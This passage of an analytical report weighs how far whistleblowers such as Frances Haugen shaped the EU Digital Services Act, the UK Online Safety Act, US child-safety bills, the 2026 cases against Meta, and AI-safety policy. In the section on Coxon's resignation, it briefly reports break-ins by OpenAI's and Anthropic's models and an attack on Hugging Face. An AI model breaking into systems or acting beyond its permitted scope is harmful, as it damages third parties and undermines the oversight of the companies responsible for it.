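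The final Act also bans advertising based on profiling children, which the draft did not. But the ban had an earlier cause, since Parliament had asked the Commission in October 2020 to consider phasing out targeted advertising altogether. Cavazzini wanted people to be able to choose a chronological feed, but the 2020 draft already mentioned an option that did not rely on profiling.

Haugen got only part of what she wanted on access to data. According to The Shift News, she asked for more access for independent researchers, investigative journalists and campaign groups, and warned that companies would call everything a trade secret if the law let them. The draft had offered data only to academics. The final Act lets researchers at non-profit groups use data that is already publicly accessible, but it gives journalists no such right of their own. It still lets a platform object to a request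 in order to protect trade secrets.

Some members thought the whole proposal was too weak for the problems Haugen described. Patrick Breyer, who was responsible for the DSA on Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee, complained in *Haugen testimony exposes EU‘s unwillingness to take back control* that the proposal would not stop companies from recording people's every action and using the records to manipulate them.

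In *Favouring Platforms over Citizens*, the political scientist Falkner (2026) gives one reason why a witness in late 2021 could have only limited influence. She collected 664 policy claims from 280 articles in two specialist news services and compared the proposed options with what the EU adopted. She focused on the four most disputed issues: tracking users, liability for users' posts, illegal content, and harmful but legal content. On these, the EU consistently chose options closer to what the platforms wanted. Falkner adds that the Commission's draft had already ruled out some of the stronger options. This fits Belfield's point about the Google protests, that experts have more influence before the terms of a debate are set.

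### The Online Safety Act

The British government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, after a 2019 white paper on the same subject. The draft already included a requirement that companies consider their algorithms when assessing risks to users. Haugen gave evidence to a joint committee of both houses of Parliament that October, and the committee's December report quoted her. She was one of more than 50 witnesses, and the committee also considered over 230 written submissions (Walsh, 2021, *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*).

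SCL's *Joint Committee makes recommendations on Online Safety Bill* (2021) reported that the committee had recommended major changes. The government published a revised Bill in March 2022. Among other things, it covered fraudulent advertising and shortened the wait before senior managers could be prosecuted for withholding information from the regulator. These two changes have little to do with Haugen's main complaint about ranking.

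The final Act, passed in October 2023, says that services should be "safe by design", which is much closer to Haugen's argument, but peers secured those words almost two years after she spoke. In between, a coroner had found that social media contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old girl, and her father had campaigned for the law for years. The Act did not give researchers access to platforms' data, and only asked the regulator to report on the question. Haugen probably strengthened the case for regulating design, but it is hard to identify a clause that Parliament would have left out without her.

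### SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in February 2024, two months before Kokotajlo left OpenAI. Its first version already barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported violations. Kokotajlo and William Saunders publicly supported the bill that summer after OpenAI opposed it. The governor vetoed it in September, and Wiener brought back whistleblower protection in SB 53 the following year.

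The insiders therefore did not give California the idea of protecting AI company staff, though they gave Wiener a well-known example of why staff might need protection. They more plausibly influenced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its restrictive agreements in August 2024, nine months before he introduced the bill.

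### Instagram's children's version and the Kids Online Safety Act

Facebook was building a version of Instagram for children under 13 when the *Journal* published the company's internal research in September 2021. In April, campaigners had asked Facebook to drop the project, and 44 attorneys general did the same in May, but the company continued. It paused work on 27 September, 13 days after the *Journal*'s story about teenage girls. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, discussed the story in his announcement, although he disagreed with it.

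The leak seems to have caused the pause, since months of public pressure had failed. AIWI's case study of Haugen credits her Senate testimony too, but she testified eight days after the pause. The case study reports that Facebook also delayed some new products for similar reasons.

Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta introduced in September 2024, are much harder to credit to any one person. They made teenagers' accounts private by default and limited who could message teenagers. By then, Arturo Béjar had testified to the Senate and dozens of states were suing Meta. Meta announced the accounts a day before a House committee was due to consider the Kids Online Safety Act. Any of these could explain the timing. Béjar later tested Instagram's safety features and found many of them ineffective.

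Haugen clearly influenced what senators proposed. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Senate hearing at which she testified, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use among children. The Signals Network's *The Facebook Files, One year later* says that lawmakers based several bills on her recommendations, but acknowledges that none had become law. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year.

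### The 2026 cases against Meta and YouTube

Haugen had more effect in the courts. On 18 November 2021, six weeks after she testified, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effect on young people. Tennessee Attorney General Herbert Slatery, who led the investigation, cited "Meta's own documents" and testimony to Congress (*AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram's Impact on Young People*, 2021).

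Many attorneys general had been worried about Instagram before the leak, as their May letter shows, but they lacked evidence that the company knew about the problem. SiliconANGLE's *US states to investigate harm Instagram does to young people* (2021) similarly noted that people had long talked about such harm, but that the company came under far more scrutiny once its documents leaked. The states' lawyers also learned from the leak which internal studies to ask for.

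The investigation led to a federal lawsuit in 2023, and four cases reached a verdict or settlement in 2026.

| Case | Decision | Amount | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found both negligent in March | $6 million | Both appealed in July |
| New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | Jury found against Meta in March, and a judge ordered more in August | $942 million | Meta said it would appeal the March verdict |
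| States against Meta, Oakland | Settlement in August | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years | The court had to approve it |
| New Mexico against Meta, on privacy and other promises | Jury found against Meta in September, and a judge set the penalty in October | $25 billion | Meta signalled an appeal |

In Los Angeles, the jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days before finding that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm, Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) breaks the award down into $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million in punitive damages from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not social media. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects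 Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict.

US law mostly protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the young woman's lawyers sued over how the companies had designed their products. Former designers such as Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had been explaining those designs in public for years. Their explanations may have helped lawyers make this argument and jurors follow it, though juries don't give reasons for their verdicts.

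A judge in New Mexico's child safety case, where Raskin had testified, found that Meta had helped fuel a mental health crisis among the state's young people and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention, on top of the jury's $375 million (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). Investors seemed unconcerned (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the $942 million total is less than six days' profit.

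The Oakland trial began on 18 August. Béjar testified that Meta put profit ahead of safety and judged its products by how often and how long people used them. The company settled the following week, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to give evidence. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the states' investigation back to the *Journal*'s 2021 reports.

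Meta agreed to much more than money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications overnight or during school hours
- no counts of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts
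- an independent auditor, who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general

Several of these terms match complaints the designers had made since 2013, when Harris asked Google to interrupt people less. The daily limit would fall to one hour if other platforms accepted similar terms. Ortutay and Chan report that about $5 billion of the payment also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying a matching amount. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) puts the guaranteed payment at $12.1 billion, which comes to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The time limits could well cost Meta more, because teenagers locked out of Instagram see no advertisements there.

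The $25 billion judgment came from a separate case about what Facebook had told its users. The judge identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, many of them by Zuckerberg or Sheryl Sandberg. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge found Facebook kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, Facebook promised to tell users when an app had misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands.

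The jury counted nearly 43.9 million violations. The legal maximum of $5,000 per violation would have brought the penalty to about $219.5 billion, but the judge set it at about $570 per violation. Meta argued that New Mexico had never shown that any resident saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and asked for a cap of $3.45 billion. The final amount could be far lower after an appeal, which New Mexico's attorney general expects to take three or four years.

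Internal warnings from employees did not change what Facebook did at the time, but years later they helped a judge conclude that the company had known better. Christopher Wylie's disclosures in 2018 also helped turn the misuse of Facebook's data into a scandal.

The investigation of Instagram is the best evidence that Haugen had a large effect. It began soon after she spoke, the officials who started it cited her documents, and their earlier worries had not led them to investigate. At the trials, prosecutors and private lawyers relied on many documents they had forced Meta to hand over, so she deserves more credit for starting the cases than for winning them.

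### Coxon's resignation, Congress and the polls

The effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is harder to assess because the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer had already given many people a concrete reason to worry. Both companies had also paused some of their testing while they added safeguards, as MPR News reported.

Congress had also started work before he resigned, since the FRONTIER Act dates from July. By early December, members had proposed two tougher measures, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

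The draft's limits on growth address something close to what worried Coxon and the signatories of the July letter. But the draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and that sounds much more like a response to the hacking. Similarly, Blumenthal's office wrote to OpenAI the day after Coxon's post, but the letter was about the attack on Hugging Face. None of the three proposals had become law.

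Opinion polls raise the same problem. In a poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) found the same broad result in all five surveys it compared.

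These figures show that Americans were worried soon after Coxon resigned, but not that he caused the worry. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 had already found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show how much opinion moved. To isolate Coxon's effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question in late August and again in mid-September, and ideally ask whether people had heard of him. Even then, the results would combine the effect of his post with that of the chief executives' calls for a slowdown.

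Coxon probably drew attention to AI risk, given the size of his audience, but it is still unknown whether he changed many minds or any bill.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, an evaluator, access much like an employee's. The company's paper *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

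OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements could fix one of the main weaknesses of insider warnings. An evaluator who can read a company's test records doesn't need an employee to risk a career by describing them. But the companies still choose the evaluators and set the terms, and could presumably end the agreements.

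Both announcements came after Coxon's resignation. OpenAI's also came after the three safety researchers it had dismissed asked the company to keep Sam Altman's earlier promise of such access. They may have made that promise more embarrassing to break, but they didn't prompt it.

The break-ins are at least as good an explanation, since they had already raised doubts about how much OpenAI let METR see. Both companies also faced the prospect of compulsory inspection, and a voluntary scheme might persuade legislators not to require it. Coxon and the dismissed researchers may have helped, but on present evidence the companies might have done the same without them.

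### Less research and more fear

Warnings can also make companies more secretive. Within weeks of Haugen's disclosures, Facebook limited access to its internal research and its lawyers gave advice about sensitive studies. The disclosures explain this timing better than any earlier event does.

The problem predated Haugen, though. In 2020, Facebook stopped Project Mercury, its experiment on quitting the platform, before anyone outside the company knew about it. A company has reasons to avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody leaks them.

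The 2026 cases may strengthen those reasons. The New Mexico judge relied on internal warnings from Facebook's employees, and a company whose staff never investigate a problem will have fewer such warnings for a court to find. Cayce Savage described this kind of thinking when she said Meta had discouraged her from counting the children who used its headsets. Ignorance probably helps a company against a charge of lying, because lying requires knowing that a statement is false, but a jury can still find the company negligent for missing a danger it should have noticed.

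The disclosure rules that Bloch-Wehba recommends would give companies less reason to avoid studying their own products. If an auditor or outside researcher is going to study teenagers on Instagram anyway, Meta gains little by cancelling its own study.

AI companies face similar complaints. AIWI's summary of 16 anonymous disclosures includes a claim that OpenAI suppressed internal research on the economic damage AI might do, while publishing work that an outside economist called self-promotional. Nothing in the summary suggests that OpenAI was reacting to a leak, so this may be ordinary public relations.

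Fear among staff is harder to measure. AIWI found those 16 anonymous cases in a single year and concluded that anonymous reports now far outpace public ones. But it chose its six named cases from a much larger number, so comparing the two totals is weak evidence for that conclusion. AIWI does describe good reasons to stay anonymous, including OpenAI's tool for tracing leaks and its subpoenas against non-profit groups that had criticised the company.

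The three researchers OpenAI dismissed feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Because they had already left, they could not observe the effect for long. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's remaining safety staff would be better evidence, particularly if it asked whether they had recently kept a concern to themselves. The answer may differ at Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs.
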